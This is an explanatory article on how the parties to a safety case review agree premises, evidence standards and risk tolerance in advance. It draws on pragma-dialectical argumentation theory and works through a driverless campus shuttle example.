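# Agreeing starting points and acceptance criteria before a safety argument is reviewed

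## What is a safety argument review, and what comes before it?

A safety argument review examines the reasons a developer or operator gives for believing that a system is safe enough to use. Those reasons usually come in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough in a particular operating context. The operating context covers the uses, users, surroundings and limits within which the safety claim should hold. Safety cases are common in the nuclear, rail, aviation, oil and defence industries, and researchers and companies have recently taken up the idea for advanced AI.

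Before a reviewer can judge such an argument, the two sides need to agree on premises, where and how the system will run, what evidence counts, and what level of risk the decision-maker can accept. Scholars of argumentation use the term "opening stage" for the point when the parties to a dispute settle such matters.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the origins of safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Until then, assurance in industries such as energy and transport had mostly meant following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts critics' objection that a developer could follow every rule without asking whether the whole system was safe. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the system counts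 as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a university wants to run a driverless shuttle between its railway station and its library. The shuttle follows a fixed two-kilometre loop in daylight, at no more than 20 kilometres per hour, and a member of staff can stop it remotely. A much shortened safety case for it might look like this.

| Part | Its job | In the shuttle's safety case |
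|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what the operator wants others to accept | The shuttle is safe enough to carry passengers on the campus loop |
| Context | Fixes the terms of the claim and its limits | This vehicle and software version; the route map; daylight, no snow or ice; a definition of "safe enough" |
| Argument | Explains why the evidence supports the claim | The operator has identified the hazards (hitting a pedestrian, hitting another vehicle, throwing a passenger to the floor in an emergency stop) and has controlled each of them |
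| Evidence | Supports the steps of the argument | A hazard study, braking tests on wet and dry road, 1,000 hours of supervised driving on the loop, records of remote-stop drills |

The pattern follows a worked example by Hawkins, a safety case for an insulin infusion pump. Its top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and almost every word of that claim needs a supporting document. A design document identifies the pump, and treatment guidelines define routine use. "Adequately safe" means that the developer has reduced every hazard to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a British legal standard. Once these terms are defined, the argument divides into one claim for each hazard in the log: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection.

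Without context, the claim has no definite meaning, since a shuttle that is safe enough on a June morning may not be safe enough in December sleet. Buhl and colleagues use slightly different labels (objectives, arguments, evidence and scope), but their "scope" means the same as "context" here. They also insist that test results alone are not a safety case. Somebody has to explain why those results are relevant and sufficient.

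### Who writes it, who reviews it and who decides

The proponent, usually the developer or operator, asserts and defends the safety claim. The reviewer tests the argument. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues describe a typical pairing in which a system engineer proposes and defends the case, and an independent safety assessor, representing the certification authority, attacks it to find its weak points. The aim is to reach a position both can accept.

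The review is followed by a decision, usually "go" or "no go", on whether to build, buy, license or deploy the system. For the shuttle, the contractor that built the vehicle writes the safety case, an independent assessor reviews it, and the city's transport office grants or refuses a permit. In some industries one body, often a regulator, both reviews the safety case and makes the decision.

Review matters because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is. Hawkins lists this confirmation bias among the main weaknesses of current practice, along with safety cases written only after the design is finished and safety cases that exist only as paperwork. It is hard to establish whether safety cases reduce accidents. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence, though most practitioners consider safety cases effective.

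### The four stages of a critical discussion

Pragma-dialectics is a theory of argument that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst founded at the University of Amsterdam. It treats argument as a rule-governed discussion meant to resolve a difference of opinion on its merits rather than by threats, rank or chance. "Pragma" refers to pragmatics, the study of what people do with words, and "dialectics" refers to the orderly exchange of claims and doubts. The theory centres on an ideal model called the critical discussion, in which a protagonist defends a standpoint against an antagonist. The antagonist only has to doubt the standpoint, so the shuttle's assessor does not have to believe that the shuttle is dangerous. *Argumentation and communicative practices*, by van Eemeren and Andone, describes the model's four stages in order.

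In the confrontation stage, one party doubts or rejects the other's standpoint, and the two find out what they disagree about. The contractor claims that the shuttle is safe enough for the loop, and the assessor does not yet accept the claim. Even at this stage, neither side may prevent the other from putting forward a standpoint or doubting one. The contractor would break this rule if it declared its braking software off limits to questions.

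In the opening stage, the parties prepare for the argument by dividing the roles of protagonist and antagonist and identifying their starting points. *Argumentation Theory and Argumentative Practices* (van Eemeren, 2017) sorts starting points into two kinds. A material starting point is a proposition that both parties accept as a premise, such as that pedestrians can step into the road anywhere on the shuttle's loop. A procedural starting point is an agreed rule about how the discussion runs and how the parties test arguments, such as that braking tests count only if the assessor has seen the raw data. The full list of tasks is long, and the parties can seldom complete it.

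In the argumentation stage, the contractor and the assessor argue in the everyday sense. The contractor gives its reasons, the assessor responds with questions and objections, and the contractor answers them. *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering* (Yuan and Kelly, 2011) contains questions for the kind of argument in the shuttle's case, which goes from "we have dealt with every identified hazard" to "the system is acceptably safe". The questions are how complete the list of hazards is, how accurate each entry is, and whether the controls are adequate.

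Yuan and Kelly recall an accident that shows why the question about completeness matters. In September 1993, an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm. A safety feature held back the braking system until both wheels were on the ground, because braking in the air can be dangerous. Crosswinds had tilted the plane so that it landed on one wheel, and the brakes did not work for about nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire. The safety feature had worked as specified, but the specification omitted a hazard.

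In the concluding stage, the parties establish whether the protagonist has defended the standpoint successfully. Either the assessor gives up the doubt or the contractor gives up the claim. The contractor might also retreat to a narrower claim, such as that the shuttle is safe enough on dry days, but this is strictly a new standpoint, which the assessor may also doubt. Even if the contractor defends the claim successfully, the transport office could still refuse the permit because of the shuttle's cost or noise.

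The opening stage comes second. Krabbe, an argumentation theorist, calls this "a vagary of nomenclature" in *On How To Get Beyond The Opening Stage* (2006) and remarks that it sometimes confuses even experts. The order makes sense because the parties cannot tell which premises and rules they will need until someone has made a claim and somebody doubts it. The contractor and the assessor would waste time agreeing on how to test tyres on ice if the claim covered only the summer term.

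### What kind of model this is

Real discussions rarely go like this. People argue before they have agreed on anything, leave premises unspoken, and return to questions that everyone thought closed. These departures don't refute the model, because it is not meant as a description. Van Eemeren writes that it "does not describe an existing reality" but portrays a discussion that is as reasonable as possible and aims only to resolve the disagreement on its merits. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser likewise call it a design.

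Analysts use the model as a standard for judging real exchanges. An analyst removes what is irrelevant from an exchange, adds what the speakers left implicit, puts the pieces in order and compares the result with the model. A move that breaks one of the rules counts as a fallacy, whichever party makes it and at whatever stage. The later theory also allows for arguers wanting to win as well as to be reasonable. For example, a contractor with a September launch date wants the assessor's agreement and has a strong incentive to present the evidence to its advantage. This is legitimate as long as the contractor stays within the rules.

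Such a standard gives practitioners limited guidance. When van Eemeren and Grootendorst presented the model to lawyers, policy-makers and academics in the late 1970s, their listeners asked what they could learn from it about how they argued in their own fields, and how it would help them argue better. By van Eemeren's account, he and Grootendorst had no adequate answer. Researchers in pragma-dialectics have devoted much of their later work to finding one, by studying courtrooms, parliaments and doctors' consultations.

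### Dialogue models in safety engineering

Safety engineers reached similar ideas in a different way. Yuan and Kelly argue that a successful review needs someone to defend the safety argument and someone to challenge it, and that the challenger is too often missing. They propose a dialogue game, a set of rules that determines which moves each participant may make and keeps a record of what each has asserted or conceded. Yuan and colleagues later built a review model of this kind for persuading and seeking information, with a software tool to run it. Early trials with users were encouraging, but they acknowledge that the quality of a review still depends largely on the reviewers' skill.

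Organised challenge has since spread. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) lists six assurance case notations that have incorporated it in some form. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a procedure in which a company appoints internal challengers who had no direct part in building the case. Both they and external reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim or its support might fail. If the company cannot readily deal with a defeater, it records the defeater as a residual doubt.

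Nearly all of this belongs to the argumentation stage, because it concerns how to attack and defend a case that already exists. The closest thing to an opening stage is Yuan and Kelly's remark that the stakeholders first agree on the goals for which they want assurance, and the developers then produce claims and arguments. Yuan and Kelly take their dialogue games from Hamblin, Mackenzie, and Walton and Krabbe, and do not cite pragma-dialectics.

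Applying the opening stage to regulation is an interpretation, even though aviation and nuclear regulators do settle a good deal with applicants before they assess a design in detail. *Investigations And The Critical Discussion Model* (2006) points out that the theory is explicitly about resolving differences of opinion, while people also use arguments to find out what is true. A good safety review does some of both, so the theory fits it imperfectly. Another difficulty is that a regulator can often impose the starting points, whereas in the model the two parties agree on them. The interpretation is useful for asking, of any review, which premises and rules both sides accepted, and whether they accepted them before the argument began or only once it was under way.

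### Four matters to settle

For a safety case, the work of the opening stage comes down to four matters.

The parties need shared assumptions, which are propositions that neither side will ask the other to prove. For example, the contractor may assume that the staff member at the remote control reacts within two seconds. If the assessor doubts this, braking tests will not resolve the disagreement, because they do not measure reaction time.

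They also need a description of the operating context. For a shuttle on a fixed loop, this fits on a page or two. It is much harder to write for a general-purpose AI system because, as Buhl and colleagues note, the system will often be widely released and many people will use it in open-ended ways.

An evidence standard fixes the kind, amount and strength of evidence that a claim requires. The contractor has 1,000 hours of supervised driving without an injury. If injuries occur independently and at a constant rate, that record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one injury in about every 330 hours, or about one a month for a shuttle that runs ten hours a day.

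Whether that is good enough depends on risk tolerance, the amount of risk the decision-maker will accept. Suppose the transport office will accept one injury in ten years of daily service. The contractor would need roughly 110,000 hours without an injury, or thirty years with a single vehicle, to support that figure at the same level of confidence from driving evidence alone. It will need other evidence, and it should find out which kinds the assessor will accept before it spends a year driving on the campus.

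## What do the parties have to agree before the argument starts?

Before the contractor and the assessor argue about the shuttle, they have to agree on assumptions, operating context, evidence and risk tolerance. They must also agree on what kind of exchange they are having, who has to prove what, and how they will tell that a point is closed. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst set out these requirements in three books between 1984 and 2004. In *On How To Get Beyond The Opening Stage*, Krabbe gathered them into one agenda of seven items, the last three of which have two parts each.

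### Krabbe's list

The first two columns below follow Krabbe, and the third applies each task to the shuttle.

| Task | What the parties decide | In the shuttle's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether to discuss the disagreement at all | The transport office asks for a reasoned review instead of a council vote |
| 2 | Whether to aim at rational conviction or at something else, such as a compromise | The assessor judges the evidence and does not trade it against an earlier launch or a lower price |
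| 3 | Which rules of discussion to follow | The assessor objects in writing, and the contractor answers every objection |
| 4 | Who defends each claim and who doubts it | The contractor defends "safe enough for the loop", and the assessor doubts it |
| 5a | Which logic sets the standard of validity and consistency | Deductive logic for steps that claim certainty, and one named statistical method for driving records |
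| 5b | How to test validity and consistency | The assessor recalculates each rate and compares the figures across documents |
| 6a | Which types of argument to admit, and what makes each one correct | Results from other sites count only if the roads and traffic are similar |
| 6b | How to test those arguments | The assessor works through a fixed set of questions for each type |
| 7a | Which propositions to accept as premises | Pedestrians can step into the road anywhere on the loop |
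| 7b | How to test whether a premise is acceptable | A site survey settles disputes about the road, and timed drills settle disputes about the remote stop |

The first task matters even though the law usually obliges an operator to go through a review, because disagreements about safety can end without the parties reaching agreement through argument. In *Argumentation Theory* (2018), van Eemeren distinguishes resolving a difference of opinion from settling it. The parties resolve it when their arguments lead them to agree on whether the claim is acceptable, and settle it when they vote, draw lots or leave the verdict to a third party. By this standard the transport office's permit is a settlement, like a judge's verdict, although either can rest largely on a reasonable exchange of arguments.

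The second task keeps bargaining out of the review. Suppose the contractor offers to cut the top speed to 15 kilometres per hour if the assessor drops a question about the brakes. The lower speed might well make the shuttle safer, but the offer gives the assessor no reason to think the brakes work.

The third task is to agree how each party may attack or defend the claim and when either has succeeded. One of van Eemeren's rules is that nobody may make the same move twice in the same role. Under this rule, a contractor could not answer a second objection by resubmitting its first report.

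The fourth task is to decide who carries the burden of proof. An assessor who only doubts the claim has nothing to prove. If the contractor replies "show us that it is dangerous", it commits the fallacy of shifting the burden of proof, which van Eemeren, Grootendorst and Snoeck Henkemans describe in the textbook chapter *Fallacies (1)* (2002). If the assessor asserts something, for example that the cameras cannot see small children, each side has a claim to defend and they must decide who goes first. The textbook borrows a principle of fairness from civil law, under which the parties begin with the claim that is easiest to defend. In an alimony dispute, a judge may tell the ex-husband to show his financial records, because his former wife has no access to his bank account. The contractor holds the camera logs, so by the same reasoning it would present them first.

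The fifth task matters in practice, even though few safety reviews begin with a debate about logic. Two competent statisticians can calculate different injury rates from the same logbook. If the contractor and the assessor agree on a method before they see the data, neither can pick the one that gives the more convenient answer.

The sixth task concerns argument schemes, the types of link between a reason and the claim it supports. Van Eemeren and Garssen's *Argument schemes* (2019) divides them into three families, each with its own basic question. An argument from signs might claim that software is sound because its manufacturer holds a quality certificate, and the assessor asks whether such certificates really go with sound software. An argument from comparison might cite a year without injuries on another campus, and the assessor asks whether that campus resembles this one. A causal argument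 might claim that a lower speed will lead to fewer injuries, and the assessor asks whether it does have that effect. The two sides might agree to admit comparisons for the vehicle's axles but exclude them for the behaviour of pedestrians.

Krabbe illustrates the list with a comic dialogue in which Polonius wants to convince Ophelia that dolphins are astoundingly intelligent. Ophelia accepts arguments from impeccable authorities and agrees that scientific journals qualify. She also grants that any species that uses proper names must be astoundingly intelligent. Polonius has read in a journal that dolphins use proper names. Krabbe remarks that these few concessions give Polonius a very strong position. An assessor who agreed that the manufacturer's test reports are authoritative and that a vehicle which detects 99% of pedestrians is safe would be in Ophelia's position. The dialogue completes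 each task in about a line, but Krabbe expects a serious attempt to take much longer.

### Material and procedural starting points

Of the ten tasks, only 7a produces material starting points; the others produce procedural ones. Roughly, a starting point is material if the contractor could use it as a reason in the safety case. "Pedestrians can step into the road anywhere" is material because it can support a claim about where the shuttle needs to brake. "The assessor must see the raw data" is procedural because it affects which claims are accepted in review but doesn't support any claim about the shuttle.

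According to the textbook, material starting points include facts, beliefs, norms and value hierarchies, and unless the parties share some minimum of these, neither will ever convince the other of anything. The parties rarely agree on them explicitly. They assume that they share them, and the better they know each other, the more often they are right. An assessor who has worked with the same railway for twenty years can leave much unsaid, but a city that has never licensed a driverless vehicle has no such history.

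The parties have to argue as if each starting point were true, but they don't have to believe it. A sceptical assessor can therefore accept a starting point to see where it leads. Suppose the contractor proposes that the shuttle's detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000. The assessor thinks the figure is optimistic but accepts it, then points out that pedestrians cross in front of the shuttle 2,000 times a day. Even if the contractor's figure is right, the detector will miss someone about every five days.

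The philosopher Hans Albert argued that every attempt at a complete justification ends in a circle, an endless regress or an arbitrary stopping point. Van Eemeren and Garssen reply that stopping is not arbitrary if both parties recognise the premise where they stop. This is a good answer for two people resolving a dispute, but it gives less assurance to a passenger, because the contractor and the assessor may agree on something false, and the review will not catch an error they share. A safety review therefore needs good ways of testing premises (task 7b) at least as much as it needs a long list of them.

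### How to check whether a premise is shared

Suppose the assessor questions a premise halfway through the review, and the contractor replies that both parties agreed on it months ago. Pragma-dialectics has an identification procedure for this situation. The parties check whether the disputed proposition is identical to any of their accepted starting points. If it is, the premise stands, and the assessor can challenge it only in a separate discussion.

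The comparison has to be literal. For example, the two sides might have agreed that the staff member at the remote control sends the stop command within two seconds of seeing a hazard. In the safety case, the contractor then writes that the shuttle begins to brake within two seconds of the staff member seeing a hazard. The second proposition also covers the delay in the radio link, and at 20 kilometres per hour, half a second of delay carries the shuttle nearly three metres further. Because the two propositions are not identical, the assessor may doubt the second one.

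The contractor then has to defend its premise in a sub-discussion, a smaller argument about that proposition alone. Alternatively, both sides may have agreed beforehand on how to handle new information. *Argumentation Theory* mentions consulting reference works and using experimental methods. For the shuttle, a test with synchronised clocks would be enough. If the contractor succeeds, the premise becomes a shared one "in the second instance". If it fails, the argument that relied on the premise fails too, and the contractor may withdraw that argument and try another.

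Van Eemeren adds that the parties should check whether the listed premises are consistent and whether their methods are adequate. Inconsistent premises are easy to write. For example, "the shuttle runs only in daylight" and "the last departure is at 18:00" are compatible in June but not in December, when it is dark by 18:00.

### What the starting-point rule forbids

Rule 6 of the pragma-dialectical code of conduct, the starting-point rule, forbids falsely presenting something as an accepted starting point or falsely denying that something is one.

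The contractor would break the first half by writing, "Since cyclists do not use the loop after six, the evening service needs no side camera." The assessor never agreed to the claim about cyclists, which is easy to miss because it sits in a subordinate clause of a sentence that seems to be about cameras. The contractor could do the same thing more openly by presenting a premise as obvious, as in "Nobody walks in front of a moving bus." *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023) lists this separately, as falsely presenting a premise as self-evident.

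The assessor would break the second half of the rule by accepting the two-second reaction time and then, after the braking tests go well, questioning the basis for that figure. The rule also protects unwritten premises if the contractor could reasonably infer them from information that anyone can check. For example, if the assessor's published guidance accepts tests on an artificially wetted road, the assessor cannot later insist on natural rain.

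This part of the rule is hard to accept when an assessor sincerely doubts an agreed premise. Suppose new drills show that tired staff take four seconds to react. Under the strict rule, the assessor has to accept the agreed premise for now and question it in another discussion. No responsible regulator would issue a permit and leave that question for later, so the parties should agree at the outset that new evidence can reopen an entry.

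Questions can also presuppose something the parties have not agreed. The textbook's example is "Who have you quarreled with today?", put to someone who may not have quarrelled with anybody. An assessor who asks "When will you repair the fault in the pedestrian detector?" does the same if nobody has established that there is a fault. A contractor who replies with a date concedes the fault. The assessor can avoid this by asking first whether the detector has a fault, and then when the contractor will repair it. Pilgram and Polcar (2007) report in *Questioning the fallacy of many questions* that, on the pragma-dialectical definition, such a question is fallacious when it falsely presupposes a shared starting point. The same question is therefore fair if the contractor has already admitted the fault.

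Circular arguments also break the rule, because they use the disputed claim, or a paraphrase of it, as though both sides had accepted it. "The shuttle is safe enough because its remaining risk is acceptable" gives no reason if "safe enough" means that the remaining risk is acceptable. Circularity can be harder to see when it spans several documents. For example, the hazard log might rate a collision with a pedestrian as "remote" and cite the safety case for the rating, while the safety case cites the hazard log.

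The rule has at least one gap, because an assessor who accepts no premises cannot break it by denying an accepted one. Forgács (2014), in *Strategic Manoeuvring and the Selection of Starting Points in the Pragma-Dialectical Framework*, finds it hard to see why any party would accept a starting point that weakens its own case. An antagonist might also keep doubting every proposed premise just to block the discussion, which Forgács would count as a fallacy even though it does not explicitly violate Rule 6. In the theory, the protagonist no longer has to defend a claim against someone who will agree to nothing, but a contractor in that position still has no permit.

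Some evidence suggests that ordinary people share the theory's standards. Between 1996 and 2008, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels asked people to rate the reasonableness of short dialogues on a seven-point scale. The dialogues contained 24 types of fallacy, and on average respondents rated all but one type below the neutral midpoint. However, the experiments covered only four of the ten rules and did not test the starting-point rule.

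### Definitions, models and values

Some items on a safety reviewer's list are hard to classify as material or procedural. Three of them matter a great deal in practice.

The parties have to agree on the meaning of some terms, such as "catastrophic", before the argument starts. If "catastrophic" means an accident with several deaths, a collision that kills one student falls into a lower class, and the contractor may need less evidence to show that it has dealt with the hazard. In pragma-dialectics, either party can ask for a definition at any stage, and the other must supply it. That works for most words, but if the parties wait to define "catastrophic", the contractor will already know which definition suits its results.

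Forgács uses the case of Terri Schiavo to show what happens when the parties cannot agree on a label. Schiavo, an American woman, had fallen into a coma, and her husband and parents disagreed about whether doctors should keep her alive by artificial means. Much depended on whether she was in a vegetative state or a minimally conscious one. The medical evidence was inconclusive, there was no consensus on a procedure for telling the two apart, and neither side would give up its label. In the end a court decided. The parties needed both a rule for using the words and a fact about the patient, and they had neither. Likewise, agreeing on what "catastrophic" means is procedural, but calling a given hazard catastrophic is a material claim that someone may have to defend.

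A modelling assumption, too, is both a proposition and the basis for a method of calculation. The limit of one injury in about 330 hours, calculated from the contractor's 1,000 hours of driving, assumes that injuries on the campus occur at a constant rate, which could be false. Suppose the shuttle completed 800 of those hours during the summer vacation, when few people were about. The assessor can accept the method but deny that one rate covers the whole year. Only 200 hours then bear on term time, and they are compatible with one injury in about 67 hours, at the same 95% confidence. It is better to write separate entries for the proposition and the method, so that the assessor can accept one without the other.

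A value judgement about tolerable harm, such as "one injury in ten years is tolerable", is material because the contractor will use it as a premise. The contractor will argue that the shuttle is safe enough because its injury rate is below the tolerable level. The judgement becomes procedural only when someone turns it into a pass mark, which is a separate step with its own difficulties. The contractor and the assessor have no authority to settle this judgement between themselves, as they can the other items. The transport office has to make it on behalf of the people who will ride on the shuttle or walk in front of it.

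### A record for the shuttle

The two sides could put their starting points on one page. Both would sign it, and the transport office would countersign entries 8 and 9.

**Claim under review:** The shuttle is safe enough to carry passengers on the campus loop.

| No. | Entry | Kind | How to check or change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The vehicle runs the software version named on the cover sheet | Material | Read the version number on the vehicle. A new version reopens the review |
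| 2 | The shuttle stays on the two-kilometre loop, in daylight, without snow or ice, at no more than 20 km/h | Material | Read the vehicle's log and the timetable |
| 3 | Pedestrians can step into the road anywhere on the loop | Material | Site survey |
| 4 | The staff member sends the stop command within two seconds of seeing a hazard | Material | Timed drills with the assessor present |
| 5 | "Catastrophic" means that an accident kills at least one person | Both | Both parties sign any change |
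| 6 | During term, injuries occur independently and at a constant rate | Material | Compare incident records month by month |
| 7 | The contractor calculates separate injury rates for term and vacation, at 95% confidence | Procedural | The assessor repeats the calculation |
| 8 | An injury rate below the figure in entry 9 is tolerable | Material | Only the transport office can change this |
| 9 | The shuttle passes if the upper limit of each injury rate is below ______ | Procedural | The transport office supplies the figure |
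| 10 | Braking tests count only if the assessor has seen the raw data | Procedural | The assessor signs for the files |
| 11 | Results from other sites count only for mechanical parts | Procedural | Both parties sign any exception |
| 12 | The contractor defends the claim above. Anyone who makes a further claim defends that claim | Procedural | Both parties sign any change |
| 13 | Either party may reopen an entry if new evidence bears on it | Procedural | Written notice, with the evidence attached |

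### Where these entries appear in a safety case diagram

Engineers often draw a safety argument as a diagram. One popular notation is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. GSN calls claims "goals" and draws them as rectangles. Circles refer to evidence, and parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how smaller claims support a larger one. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), also defines three elements for the background to a claim or strategy.

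| Element | What it holds | How far it reaches | Example from the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Information, or a reference to it, that defines or limits the claim | The whole argument below it | Entries 1, 2 and 5 |
| Assumption | A statement that the writer deliberately leaves without support | The whole argument below it | Entries 3, 4 and 6 |
| Justification | A reason for including or wording a claim, or for choosing a strategy | Only the element it is attached to | Why the contractor argues hazard by hazard |

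Entry 8 would probably go into a context box too. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (Graydon, 2014) reproduces a sample diagram from an earlier edition of the standard, in which a context box refers to the tolerability targets. "All hazards have been identified" appears there as an assumption, and the diagram includes no evidence for it, although it may be the most doubtful statement on the page.

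Most procedural entries have no obvious place in such a diagram. A justification box can record that an industry standard permits a certain kind of argument, which covers part of task 6. But no core GSN element is meant to record who carries the burden of proof or when the parties may reopen a premise. GSN does prohibit circular arguments in which a claim supports itself, even indirectly. A software tool could find such loops between boxes, but it would have more trouble recognizing that two boxes make the same claim in different words.

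An assumption box also does not show that anyone other than the writer accepts the assumption. In van Eemeren's terms, one party can assert or suppose something alone, but agreeing on the rules and premises of a discussion takes both. An assumption in a diagram is a supposition by the contractor. SCSC similarly says that the notation as a whole documents the argument its author asserts, but does not establish that the argument is true.

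The oval that marks an assumption can mean different things, too. Adelard, which sells software for drawing safety cases, suggests using it for uncertainty or for a claim that another party will address. An oval reading "the road surface is in good repair" might mean that the contractor is unsure, that the city's road department will address it, or that everyone has accepted it. The assessor needs to respond differently in each case.

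Context boxes are no clearer. Graydon finds three ways to understand a box that reads "Control System Definition". The writer may be claiming that the system in use matches the definition, identifying which system the argument is about, or pointing to a reference document. The assessor has something to check only on the first reading. If the shuttle's diagram has a context box labelled "route map", the contractor may mean only to identify the loop, while the assessor takes it as a claim that the shuttle never leaves that loop. Neither will notice the difference until roadworks force a diversion. Graydon warns that where writers and readers understand context differently, their confidence in the safety claim may be misplaced.

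A contractor can avoid some of this by printing the entry number from the signed record beside each context and assumption box. A box without a number is then only a proposal that the assessor may doubt.

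## Can everything be agreed in advance?

The shuttle's record has thirteen entries, but none covers glare from a low sun, a dead radio link or a passenger in a wheelchair. The contractor and the assessor could add entries for months and still miss one they later need. But if they missed nothing, the review might have little left to decide. In *On How To Get Beyond The Opening Stage*, Krabbe calls these two difficulties the completion problem and the fixity problem, and proposes a way to avoid both.

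### The completion problem

The reasoning comes down to three steps:

1. A useful argument needs enough shared premises, enough admissible types of argument and enough agreed ways of testing both.
2. Before the argument starts, nobody knows which arguments the protagonist will put forward or where the antagonist will object.
3. Therefore nobody can tell, before the argument starts, whether the parties have agreed on enough.

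The second step is a matter of degree. A city that has licensed forty shuttles can predict most of an assessor's questions about the next one, while a city with its first application cannot. Even the experienced city will sometimes meet a contractor with a new kind of sensor, which may raise questions the city did not predict.

Krabbe adds three complications. First, the list of possible premises is endless. The parties can shorten it by agreeing on ways to test premises instead of on the premises themselves, but then they have to agree on the tests. In the comic dialogue about dolphins, Ophelia accepts a whole philosophical book on acceptable premises in one line, whereas real parties would have to go through it section by section. Second, the parties may disagree about a proposed entry and need some way to deal with that. Third, agreement at the start does not prevent surprises. After Polonius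 gives his argument, Ophelia asks how he knows that dolphins use proper names. He cites the journal, but she stops him because she has expressed a doubt and they must first go back to the opening stage.

### The regress of opening stages

Suppose the contractor proposes to admit simulated driving as evidence, and the assessor refuses. To resolve this by argument, they need shared premises about simulators, so the contractor proposes that a simulator is accurate if it reproduces fifty recorded emergency stops. The assessor doubts this too. They now need a third discussion, about what it takes to reproduce a stop, and that discussion needs its own starting points. Every discussion has an opening stage that can produce a new disagreement, so the parties may never get back to discussing the shuttle's safety.

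Van Eemeren and Grootendorst allow sub-discussions about disputed premises, in which the parties keep the premises and rules of the original discussion. A sub-discussion therefore needs no opening stage of its own, which prevents a regress of opening stages.

Krabbe objects that some premises need special rules. In his example, the main dispute is about a moral claim, but one premise belongs to applied mathematics. Nobody would demand a deductive proof of the moral claim, but the parties may well want one for the mathematical premise. The contractor could run into the same difficulty by arguing that the emergency-stop software can never lock up. The shuttle's record contains a statistical method for injuries and a rule about braking data, and neither helps to check a proof about software. If doubts can require new rules, Krabbe continues, the parties would have to return to the opening stage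 each time one of them expresses a doubt.

That last step goes too far, because the parties can keep the original rules by default and add one only where a premise needs it. A doubt about the staff member's reaction time needs no new rule, because the record already lists timed drills. A more serious problem is that the provision only carries over rules the parties have already accepted, so it cannot help when they disagree about the rules themselves, as they do over simulated driving.

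### The fixity problem

Suppose the parties do manage to complete the opening stage. Krabbe then sees the opposite difficulty:

1. A completed opening stage fixes the logic, the admissible types of argument and the available premises.
2. Together, these determine whether an acceptable argument for the claim exists.
3. Therefore the opening stage all but determines the outcome, and the argumentation stage, which most people regard as the heart of the process, has hardly anything left to do.

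The contractor's 1,000 hours without an injury, only 200 of them in term, show how this can happen. Suppose the transport office fills the blank in entry 9 with one injury in 300 hours. With a single rate for the whole year, the upper limit is about one in 330, and the shuttle passes. With the separate rates that entry 7 requires, the limits are about one in 267 for the vacation and one in 67 for term, and the shuttle fails. Everyone already knows the hours, so choosing between one rate and two decides whether the shuttle passes.

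The argument for fixity has two weak points. Its second step assumes that the parties already have all their premises. But they can agree on procedures for bringing in new information, as Krabbe acknowledges in a later paper, *Predicaments of the Concluding Stage* (2007). To pass under entry 7, the shuttle needs roughly 700 more hours in term and 100 more in the vacation without an injury. The parties can agree on the method and the pass mark today, even though nobody will know until next year whether the shuttle passes.

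The third step is mistaken because the parties can agree on premises without knowing everything that follows from them. The printed digits of a sudoku determine its solution, but someone still has to find it. Similarly, a large part of an assessor's job is working out whether the agreed premises support the safety claim.

Fixing the rules is therefore a problem mainly when the parties choose them after seeing the facts. In a safety review, it is good to fix the test before anyone knows the result, because neither side can then adjust the test to suit itself.

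### Four places for the work

Krabbe's remedy is to spread the tasks over four places instead of doing them all in the opening stage. One of these places is a metadialogue, a discussion about the discussion, which the parties enter when they need to during the argument. They then return to where they were.

| Place | What Krabbe puts there | In the shuttle's review |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | Whether to discuss, whether to aim at rational conviction, and which rules to follow | A city ordinance prescribes a technical review with written objections |
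| The opening stage | Who defends and who doubts, which logic to use, and which types of argument to admit | The contractor defends the claim, and results from other sites count only for mechanical parts |
| A metadialogue during the argument | Details of how to test logic, types of argument and premises | The parties pause to decide whether an electronic brake controller is a mechanical part |
| The argument itself | Further premises, as the antagonist concedes them | The assessor grants that the tyres are new |

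Premises can go in any of the last three places. To prevent a regress, Krabbe limits the reduced opening stage to offers, acceptances and rejections. The contractor proposes an entry and the assessor accepts or rejects it. Neither argues about it, so they never need another opening stage. Metadialogues involve argument, so a regress remains possible there in theory. Krabbe tolerates this because real discussions are always finite.

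Krabbe expects the remedy to ease the completion problem but not fully solve it. He included the paper in *Exploring Dialogue* (Krabbe, 2026), a collection of what he considers his best philosophical essays on argumentation.

The remedy works well for premises. If the assessor rejects the two-second reaction time, the contractor loses little, because it can defend the figure later with drills. The remedy works less well for rules that the review cannot do without. If one side rejects every proposed way of calculating injury rates, the parties can only make further offers, because they are banned from arguing. Krabbe illustrates how hard it is to get past an opening stage with the Paris peace conference on Vietnam, where delegates debated the shape of the table for months in 1968 and 1969. They were opening a negotiation, so negotiating the starting points does not guarantee a quick start.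 A regulator can break such a deadlock by imposing a rule, but then the parties have not agreed on it.

Offers and acceptances can also bring back the bargaining that the second task on Krabbe's list was meant to prevent. The contractor might accept a stricter braking test in return for a narrower definition of "catastrophic". Both entries would then reflect what the parties wanted rather than what they had reason to believe. The parties can reduce this risk by accepting or rejecting each entry separately.

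Real discussions are finite, but many end only because somebody runs out of time or money. In the 2007 paper, Krabbe recalls that when he and his brother argued as children, whoever first remembered to state an opinion and shout "Bang!" won the argument. For adults, he suggests that either party may propose to end the discussion, but must pay a small fine if the other refuses. A safety review could instead set a time limit on metadialogues, such as two weeks, after which the transport office decides.

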